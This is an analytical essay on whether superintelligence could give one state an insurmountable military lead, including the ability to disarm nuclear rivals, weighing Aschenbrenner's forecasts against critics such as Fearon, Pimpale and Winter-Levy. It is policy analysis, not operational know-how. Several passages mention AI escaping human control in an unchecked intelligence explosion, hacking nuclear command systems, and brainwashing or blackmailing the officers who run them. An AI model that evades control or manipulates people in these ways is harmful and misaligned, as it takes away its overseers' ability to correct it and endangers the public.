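# Would superintelligence open a military gap like that between modern and nineteenth-century forces?

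## The 2024 claim and the terms it uses

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how artificial intelligence would develop over the following decade. He argued that a state with superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field) would within a few years outclass every military that lacked it. Aschenbrenner (2024) likened the contest to "21st century militaries fighting a 19th century brigade of horses and bayonets". He also thought that the stronger side could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them. If he is right, the threat of nuclear retaliation, on which the major powers have relied since the early Cold War, would no longer protect the weaker side.

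The line about bayonets is a single bullet point in a list of things superintelligence might do. Aschenbrenner argues for it in a later chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", which describes a race between the United States and China that he wants the United States to win. He writes that it "seems clear" that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed, but only that it "seems likely" that nuclear forces would fall too. He also concedes that nobody knows the limits of science, or how many frictions might slow things down.

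### The author

Aschenbrenner comes from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* He worked at the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency business that later collapsed, and then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves.

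OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and accounts of the reason differ. Woo and Palazzolo, citing one unnamed person, reported in The Information that the company had fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives Aschenbrenner's own account. He said he had written a memo calling the company's defences against foreign theft of its AI badly inadequate, and had shown it to members of the board after a serious security incident. The personnel department gave him a formal warning. Some months later, the company dismissed him over a safety document he had shared with outside researchers, which he said OpenAI considered sensitive because it mentioned planning for human-level AI by 2027–2028. The company did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so these details rest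 on his word. The dispute has some bearing on the essay because Aschenbrenner argues there that China could steal the key methods from American laboratories, which would shorten any head start the United States has.

That same year he founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, on the premise that AI would be the main driver of world market returns for a decade (Buchwald 2026, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a summary published the month the essay came out, already warned that he was not a disinterested party. The fund grew to more than $20 billion, then came close to ruin in July 2026 when AI stocks it had borrowed heavily to buy fell. By November it managed over $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner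 plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He therefore earns money when his forecasts of AI progress turn out right, and sometimes when investors merely believe them, though this has no bearing on military questions such as whether a submarine can hide.

### AGI, the intelligence explosion and the dates

The military claim depends on a forecast about AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Kannegieter (2024), who criticizes the essay in Lawfare, describes Aschenbrenner's AGI similarly, as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Aschenbrenner's more specific test is whether the system could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He picks that job because people do it entirely at a computer, so a machine could take it over without robots or a laboratory. He allows that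 robotics may take longer.

Aschenbrenner expects that once AI can do AI research, it will cause a rapid rise in AI capability, called an intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine. Aschenbrenner estimates that with the chips he expected to exist by 2027, developers could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that these could do ten years' worth of work on better algorithms in a year or less. They would have to share a limited stock of computing power for their experiments, which he regards as the most important bottleneck, but he thinks they would work around this limit enough to reach ten times the present pace.

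The product would be superintelligence, a term he uses to cover both quantity and quality. Billions of copies would think orders of magnitude faster than people do, and problems that hold human scientists up for decades would look obvious to them. He compares the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. A single atomic bomb did to Hiroshima roughly what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, and seven years later the hydrogen bomb had a thousand times that yield.

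He predicts AGI around 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, or as early as 2028 if everything moves quickly. In a slower scenario he sketches, systems that can almost replace an engineer, but have blind spots, would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026–27. A year later, systems that automate more than 90% of the work would raise that factor above three. It would reach ten in 2028–29, when superintelligence would also arrive. He says the error bars are large and that progress could stall for lack of training data. He expects the flood of new technology in fields outside AI, including weapons, mainly in the 2030s, with perhaps a few years' delay for robots. So far, events can test only his forecast of AI progress, because his main military prediction is not yet due.

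The most recent statement on that forecast is Aschenbrenner's own, in a letter to his investors. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, on a German stock-market site, dates the letter to 24 November 2026 and quotes him as writing that recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI, is beginning. *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, cites the Wall Street Journal and adds that he expects "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless someone bans AI, and that 2027 may be the last year to feel normal. He has therefore hardly moved his dates in two and a half years. A start to self-improvement in late 2026 would fit his slower path, and 2028 was already his early date for superintelligence. But a fund manager's letter to his clients is weak evidence that the forecast is on course. Establishing that would require measurements of how much AI research AI systems do.

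### Comparisons of very different size

The brigade with bayonets is the most memorable and most extreme of Aschenbrenner's historical comparisons. In the military chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a lead of one, two or three years would be worth. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

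He then asks the reader to imagine the military history of the twentieth century, from horses and trenches to nuclear missiles and stealth aircraft, squeezed into less than a decade. This describes how fast military technology would change. How far ahead one side would get depends on how long the other side went without the same rate of progress.

The nineteenth-century brigade in Aschenbrenner's comparison is more than a century behind its opponents, but he doesn't say how long a lead in superintelligence would produce such a gap. He is comparing forces that have superintelligence with the arsenals that existed before it. He uses the Spanish conquest of the Americas to make a different point, that whoever controls superintelligence might seize power from the US government. Cortés had about 500 Spaniards against the Aztec empire, and Pizarro had about 300 against the Inca. Each empire had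 several million people. Aschenbrenner credits the Spanish victories to strategic and diplomatic cunning as well as better technology, so even by his account the conquests don't show the effect of technology alone.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart these comparisons are. Call the calendar time by which one state has superintelligence before its rival the lead, *L*. Call the number of years of progress, at the earlier human pace, that the leader makes in one calendar year the speed-up factor, *s*. During the lead the leader makes *s* × *L* years of progress and the rival, still working at the old pace, makes *L*. The technology gap at the end is the difference:

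gap = *L* × (*s* − 1)

A century of progress in a decade is a speed-up factor of ten. At that rate, a lead of one year produces a gap of nine years, two years produce 18, and three years produce 27. Only the three-year lead, the longest Aschenbrenner mentions, produces a gap as large as the one in the Gulf War. An army of 2024 would be 124 years ahead of one from 1900, the end of the nineteenth century. Opening that gap takes a lead of nearly 14 years at a factor of ten, or a factor of about 42 with a lead of three years. Aschenbrenner writes "less than a decade", so his own factor is somewhat above ten, which shifts the figures a little in his favour. The formula leaves out the time needed to build the weapons and train people to use them, which would shift the figures the other way.

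Evidence for one comparison is therefore not evidence for another. If historians agreed that technology decided the Gulf War, that would support a claim about a gap of two or three decades between conventional armies. It would leave open what happens at a gap of 120 years, or against an enemy with nuclear missiles, which Iraq did not have. Likewise, everyone can accept that cavalry with bayonets would lose to a modern army without accepting that a two-year lead would put anybody in the cavalry's position. Aschenbrenner does not strictly need the cavalry comparison. He says that no godlike advances are necessary, and most of his case would survive if a lead of two or three years gave only the degree of superiority seen in the Gulf War, provided that this is enough against a nuclear power.

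### Decisive advantage and nuclear weapons

A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat a rival's forces without suffering losses that would deter the attempt. Aschenbrenner does not formally define the term, but he means about the same thing when he writes of obliterating a rival's military power without significant casualties. The condition about losses is the harder one to meet. A state with better aircraft, tanks and software than its enemy still lacks a decisive advantage if the enemy can destroy its cities in retaliation.

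Nuclear powers arrange their arsenals to keep that reply available. The largest of them spread their weapons over three kinds of launcher, which strategists call the legs of a triad:

- **Land-based missiles.** Some stand in silos, underground shafts of reinforced concrete whose positions an enemy knows but can destroy only with a very accurate hit. Others travel on mobile launchers, usually heavy trucks, and survive by moving and hiding.
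- **Submarines.** They carry ballistic missiles and patrol for weeks or months under water, where an enemy has great difficulty finding them.
- **Bombers.** They are vulnerable on the ground and slow by comparison with a missile, but crews can get them into the air on warning, and commanders can call them back.

The United States, Russia and China have all three, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Countries mix them because each leg has a different weakness, so a single technical breakthrough by the other side should not expose everything at once.

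A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive a first attack. Counterforce is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, and it must meet an unusually high standard. An army that destroys 95% of the enemy's tanks has won a conventional battle, but an attacker who destroys 95 of 100 nuclear warheads leaves five, each of which could wreck the centre of a large city. A defender can therefore be far inferior by every ordinary measure and still be able to launch a second strike.

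Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons is, in effect, that counterforce would succeed. He says better sensors would find mobile launchers on land and even the quietest current submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. He adds that AI might discover something entirely new, such as a way to switch off all the warheads from a distance. He does not discuss silos or bombers separately.

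## The case that a lead of a few years would be insurmountable

Aschenbrenner never sets out his military argument as a list, but it has seven steps. He gives most of the first four in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chapter on the intelligence explosion, and the rest in the military chapter. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and within about a year their work yields superintelligence.
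2. Their owners set billions of these systems to work on science and engineering, including weapons. Developers can copy one trained system as often as their chips allow, so nobody has to train each artificial scientist separately.
3. Decades of progress in military technology pass in a few years.
4. Superintelligence also solves robotics. Robots run the factories and build more factories, and the leader turns out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
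5. Conventional forces from before superintelligence have no chance against weapons that are both better and more numerous.
6. The leader finds the rival's nuclear weapons, sabotages them, or shoots down the missiles that get off the ground.
7. All of this happens before the rival catches up.

Aschenbrenner assumes the last step whenever he speaks of a lead, but he doesn't state it separately. Yet the other six steps matter little if the rival catches up in time.

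Aschenbrenner's argument requires a great many advances made quickly, but each can be fairly ordinary. The coalition beat Iraq with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, none of which defied known physics. His uncertainty about the limits of science is therefore less of a problem for the argument.

### Why research would speed up

Aschenbrenner expects AI research to speed up only tenfold, despite a roughly millionfold increase in the effort behind it, because chips for experiments would be in short supply.

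Aschenbrenner uses rough figures to argue that artificial researchers would accelerate AI progress, rather than only maintain its old rate, even if ideas get harder to find. Over four years, AI algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If the same ratio holds for artificial researchers, a 100-fold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run 100 times as many of them, and the next 100-fold gain would need only ten times as many. Each round would then supply more researchers than the next round requires.

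Aschenbrenner credits a friend, James Bradbury, with the counterargument he finds most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, and Bradbury attributes this to a lack of chips. If he is right, adding researchers without adding chips would not help much. Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that many academics work on the wrong problems, don't know what the laboratories know, and can't copy themselves or spend a decade checking every line of a program. These differences are a fair reason not to treat academics as a test case, but they don't establish the factor of ten, which remains his judgement.

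### Years or months

Aschenbrenner makes two claims about how long a lead must be, and they rely on different mechanisms. His main claim, which he illustrates with the Gulf War, is that one to three years could be enough. The leader would use that time to invent weapons, build them in quantity and equip its forces with them.

Situational Awareness also makes a stronger claim, that a lead of a few months might be enough. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a few months could separate AI of roughly human level from AI far above it, and the leader might win with the first superintelligences alone, before putting them to general use. It suggests that they could shut down the rival's armed forces by hacking. It also suggests that a limited swarm of drones could threaten to kill every enemy leader and official, and their families, instantly, and that the leader could design a disease that strikes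 only certain ethnic groups, or one for which it alone has the cure. It hedges this claim more heavily than its main one, with "plausible" and "perhaps".

The claim about a lead of months can't rest on better tanks and aircraft. With a speed-up factor of ten, a six-month lead produces a technology gap of four and a half years, much less than the 20 to 30 years he attributes to the coalition. The claim has to rest on what the AI can do almost immediately, mostly through computers. Of the methods he lists, only hacking would disarm an opponent. The drones and the disease are threats to kill, and a nuclear power can answer them with its own threat as long as its missiles work.

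The same worry about a lead of months appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, the Chinese project trails the American one by months, and officials in Washington wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. *AI 2027* does not explain how such an attack would disarm a nuclear power.

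### Winning by quantity

Aschenbrenner allows a few years' delay for robots, to solve the software, test it in the physical world and build the first machines by conventional means. The delay would hold up both sides, so it need not shorten the lead, but it would give the rival time to get superintelligence before the leader has a robot army. Suppose the lead is two years and each side needs three years to get from superintelligence to robot factories. The leader still has its factories two years before the rival does, but by the time they are ready the rival has had superintelligence for a year and can use it to design countermeasures. The comparison with bayonets covers only a force from before superintelligence, so it would not describe the opponent that the robot army faced.

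Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has worked on these questions for about two decades, gives the factories a much larger role. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast interview released the same month as Aschenbrenner's essay, he argued that industry grows slowly now partly because every new factory needs workers, and the supply of workers barely grows. Once AI and robots do the work, he argued, the whole industrial system can expand as fast as it can copy its own parts.

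Duckweed doubles in a couple of days, so fast copying is physically possible. For machines, Shulman looked at how soon each kind of equipment repays the money or energy spent on it. An advanced AI chip sold for about $30,000, the price of 300 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. The best solar panels in sunny places took about eight months to return the energy used to make them. He thought a further tenfold improvement was within reach, which would cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

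His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complex organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones, so a complex economy might need years to double. Shulman replied that large animals grow slowly mainly because they have to find food and, in humans, learn. Breeders who supply unlimited feed get enormous chickens in six weeks, and developers can copy a trained AI without retraining it. This answers the biological objection, but the one-month figure still depends on a tenfold improvement that nobody has yet made. Shulman also conceded that rapid expansion would raise costs, because someone has to build the plants that make the chips and panels.

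The military result depends heavily on how fast output doubles. Aschenbrenner speaks of economic growth of 30% a year and beyond. At 30%, output after three years is 2.2 times what it was, which is an extraordinary boom but hardly enough on its own to overwhelm a rival with drones. If output doubles every month, it is 4,096 times as large after one year. Aschenbrenner also mentions several doublings a year as a possibility, and his picture of thousands of interceptors for every missile fits that rate much better than 30%.

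Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a war with a state one or two years behind "might be no contest". He described tens of thousands of interceptors per missile and perhaps 100 billion drones the size of mice or insects, which would have to steer themselves because no country has enough people to operate them. He thought very large numbers of AI systems as good as the best human workers would be enough for this, even if none were far cleverer than people.

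He also argued that a state with self-copying industry could make its industrial and military lead permanent by spreading that industry over the oceans and into space, where no government owns the sunlight and minerals. A rival that acquired the same technology a year later would find much of this territory already occupied. Aschenbrenner's military chapter doesn't make this argument. The two men's other examples are almost the same, including the Gulf War and mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear weapons, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent estimates.

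### Weapons that leave deterrence standing

A state could gain a great deal without being able to disarm a nuclear rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made this distinction more carefully than Aschenbrenner had, dividing the "superweapons" that AI might discover by their effect on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

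Some of the military technologies that superintelligence might produce would give a state "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue rivals in most disputes while nuclear retaliation remained possible. Proposed examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Other technologies would give a state a "strategic monopoly", the power to impose its will on everyone. Sensors that made the ocean transparent and exposed submarines could contribute to this, as could a way of pinpointing every mobile launcher or a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. Superintelligence might also produce weapons that nobody can yet foresee.

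Aschenbrenner tends not to separate outclassing conventional armies from disarming nuclear powers, and moves from one to the other within a few paragraphs, though he is less confident about disarmament. In Hendrycks and colleagues' terms, someone could accept everything he says about conventional war and conclude only that superintelligence brings subnuclear dominance. That would still matter a great deal to a country such as Taiwan or Poland, but it would not let the leading country dictate to Russia or China.

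Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with him that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, and they also use a tenfold speed-up of AI research as an illustration. They give no figure for the lead a state would need. They add a condition missing from the seven steps, that the leader must keep control of its AI. They think losing control is highly likely if people let AI research run itself at full speed, and then no state would have the advantage. They therefore oppose a race for monopoly, and they expect rivals would respond to one with sabotage.

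### A cheaper route to a first strike

The most detailed nuclear version of the argument is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must manage at once. It must keep the defender from launching on warning, before the first warheads land. It must destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survives. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which Pimpale thinks would be easier if accurate, low-yield warheads killed tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

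He thinks cost has kept these out of reach, and he expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state could then afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. His forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an earlier and longer version of the argument by Pimpale, says that it doesn't require superintelligence either. The paper describes AI systems as tireless digital colleagues that do most of the design work, while people still run the experiments.

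The central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio favours the attacker. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in cost, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, level with the missile. The ratio would then favour neither side, though a much richer state might still win. In his own example, the interceptor falls to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, which would favour the defender but requires a hundredfold fall.

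Even the tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate what AI could save. Research accounts for 28% to 48% of their spending and administration for 21% to 22%. Building and launching the rockets accounts for the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total cost would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that this is possible, using the example of a star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, and most of the difference is design and testing. He also expects larger savings on military products, which carry more paperwork and require staff with security clearances.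 His argument depends on how many other components owe most of their cost to design and testing.

Pimpale and Shulman disagree about whether rivals could agree to a treaty. Pimpale thinks the leading state would have no reason to sign, since only the other side would gain. Shulman argued that each bloc would fear being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant, so both should want a deal while the winner is uncertain. Both could be right if a treaty appeals to rivals before anyone knows who will lead, but the eventual leader then loses interest. Aschenbrenner is closer to Pimpale, and calls hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful.

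### Which steps the argument needs

Every version of the argument requires a large gap in AI capability, but not all require superintelligence. Rapid invention and mass production can partly substitute for each other. The coalition in 1991 had better weapons and no great superiority in numbers, while the leader in Shulman's version could win largely by numbers. The leader in Pimpale's version needs only known designs at much lower prices, not a century of new technology or robot factories. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive relies on hacking rather than on large-scale use of new weapons.

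Outclassing a rival's conventional forces is enough to defeat a country without nuclear weapons, but not a nuclear power. The argument that a lead would be insurmountable against Russia or China must therefore include disarming their nuclear forces. Conventional superiority may not even be necessary against a nuclear power, because an attacker that had destroyed every enemy warhead could demand surrender by threatening to use its own.

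Within that step, attacking weapons before launch and intercepting them afterwards can make up for each other's failures. Suppose the defender has *N* warheads, the attacker destroys a share *p* of them before launch, and its defences stop a share *q* of the rest. The number that get through is:

*N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

If a country has 600 warheads and an attacker destroys 95% of them before launch, 30 remain. If the attacker's missile defences stop 90% of those, three get through. The attacker doesn't need either method to be perfect, though the prospect of three warheads may still deter it. This calculation assumes that the missile defences work as well in war as they did in tests, and that the defender fires all its remaining warheads at once.

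The last step, finishing before the rival catches up, is indispensable. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI to prepare a disarming strike, and he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. He thinks the lead could grow as better AI speeds up AI research, and that greater secrecy might stop laboratories learning from one another. But the leader may want to use part of its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might have to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, and Shulman said in the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours that having two years rather than two months for such work could make an enormous difference. A two-year lead with a six-month pause leaves 18 months for weapons. With a tenfold speed-up, the pause reduces the technology gap from 18 years to 13 and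 a half.

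## The case that nuclear retaliation would remain possible

Some writers accept most of what Aschenbrenner says about research, factories and drones but reject his conclusion, because they don't expect AI to let anyone disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes this case in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. Fearon uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, so he means his argument to apply even to the strongest AI that Aschenbrenner imagines. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued similarly in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their reasoning more fully in an interview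 that 80,000 Hours released in March 2026.

### Why wealth and armies count for less

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed war because a state that has them can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and about 2% of China's, and the United States has thousands more warheads, yet nobody can safely invade it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of the North's, but that this has given the two countries very little influence over anything the North cares about. Fearon expects that economic growth from AI would help no more against a nuclear power.

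Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects a country's territory and government much better than its influence abroad. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate was not worth a nuclear exchange to the United States. They expect that a state with AGI could win proxy wars almost at will even if its rivals' missiles still worked. Fearon also thinks the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize disputed territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Both arguments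 are compatible with what Hendrycks and his co-authors call subnuclear dominance.

*Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books that challenge the idea that mutual deterrence reduces the pressure on states to compete. But Fearon's argument depends only on the narrower claim that invading a country is too dangerous if it can still destroy the invader's cities. A government can believe this and still spend heavily on new missiles.

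### An opponent cleverer than people

Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI hacked a country's nuclear command system, he replies, the country could cut the system off from outside networks. He has no answer if the AI then brainwashed or blackmailed the officers who run the system, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be anyone's main worry by then. If the attacker had a perfect missile defence, he argues, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. He writes that it "would really be something" if AI could catch every smuggler.

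He thinks it is more useful to ask what no intelligence could do. A superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics. If a general chose his line of attack by tossing a coin in private, it couldn't know the choice before he gave the order. Nor could it reliably forecast something as complicated as whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because nobody could collect all the information needed.

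Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a little unfair to Fearon, who argues only that unlimited speculation is no guide to policy, not that what we can't imagine won't happen. But the limits he sets are loose, as he admits, and a disarming strike need not break any of them; for example, an attacker that can see a missile truck doesn't have to predict where it will go.

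The gorilla comparison damages some of the arguments for deterrence much more than others.

### Almost all is not enough

A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, because the defender needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could make the attack a disaster. The attacker must also reach any spare weapons in hidden stores, and must hit everything at about the same time.

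The gorilla comparison makes no difference here, because a warhead does the same damage however clever the attacker is. The attacker would still have to meet the same standard, though superintelligence might help it do so.

Governments could lower the bar for a first strike by deciding to tolerate more damage. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The other school, which American governments have long supported, calls its aim damage limitation and sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A president from the second school might attack with an imperfect plan, or credibly threaten to. Winter-Levy says how much damage a country would accept is a political question that can't be settled by better technology.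 The amount also depends on what leaders think will happen if they don't attack.

### Cheap countermeasures

A defender may not need AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani suggested to 80,000 Hours that a country could hang netting over its roads and build decoy vehicles that look and move like missile launchers. Winter-Levy added that launchers could drive faster, and that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon proposes more exotic options, such as hiding weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. A colleague of his suggested that the United States and Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of each other's navies. Russia has already begun to pursue an unconventional option with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Fearon thinks American missile defence helped to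 prompt it.

Greater-than-human ingenuity is a serious problem for this argument, because these countermeasures are all human answers to search methods that humans have thought of. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, found it surprising that deterrence might depend on AI still struggling to see through chicken wire over a highway. A country can't design a decoy to fool a sensor it doesn't know about. Even if every new sensor has a cheap countermeasure, the defender has to learn what the sensor detects and respond before the attacker uses it.

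Pimpale also argues that a defender with weaker AI might pay more for each new silo than the attacker pays for the missiles to destroy it. This is plausible for silos and submarines, which are expensive, but much less plausible for netting, because a defender can cover a lot of road for the price of one satellite.

### A plan nobody can rehearse

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together under real conditions. An air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators run it every day and can correct their mistakes, whereas a disarming strike happens only once.

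A disarming strike with many steps could easily fail even if each step is very reliable. If 1,000 steps must all succeed, and each independently works 99.9% of the time, the strike has a 37% chance of success. If each step works 99.99% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. A planner would need thousands of realistic trials of each step to tell these two cases apart. Assigning spare weapons to each target would help, but failures may not be independent, since one good decoy could fool every sensor of the same type.

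Cyberattacks face the same difficulty. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker can't test its malware on the enemy's real command network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could build a replica, but it would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

Superintelligence would weaken this argument without removing it. It might build far better simulations, and the attacker could practice some parts of the plan. A navy could follow a rival's submarines for months in peacetime and count how often it lost them. But this wouldn't show how the crews would behave in a real war, or whether the rival was holding a countermeasure in reserve. Human leaders would also have to decide whether to trust the plan, and the further the AI's reasoning went beyond theirs, the less of it they could check. They might come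 to trust the AI after years of excellent advice on other matters, though none of that advice would have concerned an attack like this one.

Leaders do sometimes use untested weapons. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having test-fired that design, but it would not have lost any cities if the bomb had failed. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and would risk the country on that claim. Winter-Levy thinks a president would worry more about nuclear war than about losing an AI race, because leaders know what nuclear war looks like.

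### Whether the defender would have time

A state that sees the danger coming can build more weapons, disperse them, or prepare to launch on warning so that incoming missiles hit empty silos. Winter-Levy expects nuclear powers to do what is necessary, since few things matter more to them. Pimpale is less sure they would notice in time. He writes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attack without warning would catch them there. In his shorter article, Pimpale adds that missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He thinks AI that finds software flaws might delay or confuse an early-warning system even if it couldn't take the system over. States could at least solve the garrison problem easily by keeping some of the launchers on the road.

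Destroying the government may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if the leadership was gone. Goldstein and Salib imagine states going further, with arsenals that fire automatically unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. A desperate state could also hide a stockpile and threaten to detonate it in place, which might cause a nuclear winter that would ruin everyone. Missile defence would be useless against that threat, because the state would not need to launch anything.

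These measures all take time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI brings new military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there will be periods when their weapons are vulnerable. He said a rival could see thousands of new sensors in the ocean or a huge missile defence under construction, but might not notice that the leader had suddenly become much better at analysing satellite images it already had. Aschenbrenner's and Shulman's robot factories would therefore give the rival more warning than an improvement in intelligence analysis, though better analysis alone wouldn't supply the weapons for an attack.

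Winter-Levy and Lalwani seem most open to changing their minds on this point. Lalwani said that if AI went from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, it "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. Winter-Levy still expected testing, new doctrine and political hesitation to slow the leader down. Fearon concedes less, clearly accepting only that highly effective mind control would overturn his argument if one side had it before the other.

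### Acting on mistaken fears

A country can keep its ability to retaliate and still be in more danger than before. Winter-Levy noted that launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that lets junior officers launch missiles because it fears losing contact with them makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Pledges to keep a human in control of launch decisions offer only limited protection. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that nuclear states have not agreed on what such pledges mean or how to enforce them.

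Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side considers attacking because it fears that the other is about to. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a nuclear war could still happen because a government believed otherwise.

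Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale University, is more pessimistic about the technology itself. His *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) argues that AI, combined with drones, hacked phones and sensors in space, already provides a way to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. Fearon and Winter-Levy doubt that this will become possible. Bracken gives the example of car insurers, who can use a phone app to work out how a customer drives and whether a teenager has borrowed the car. The example shows how much AI can infer from a stream of data, but the customer installed the app in return for a discount, whereas a missile crew will try to supply no data or false data.

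Yet Bracken doesn't predict lasting dominance for anyone. He expects rivals to copy or counter each advance before long, which is partly why he thinks the next 15 years will be more dangerous. His earlier FPRI study, *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), identified building more missiles as one likely response when better tracking makes them harder to hide.

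## The case that adoption, not invention, sets the pace

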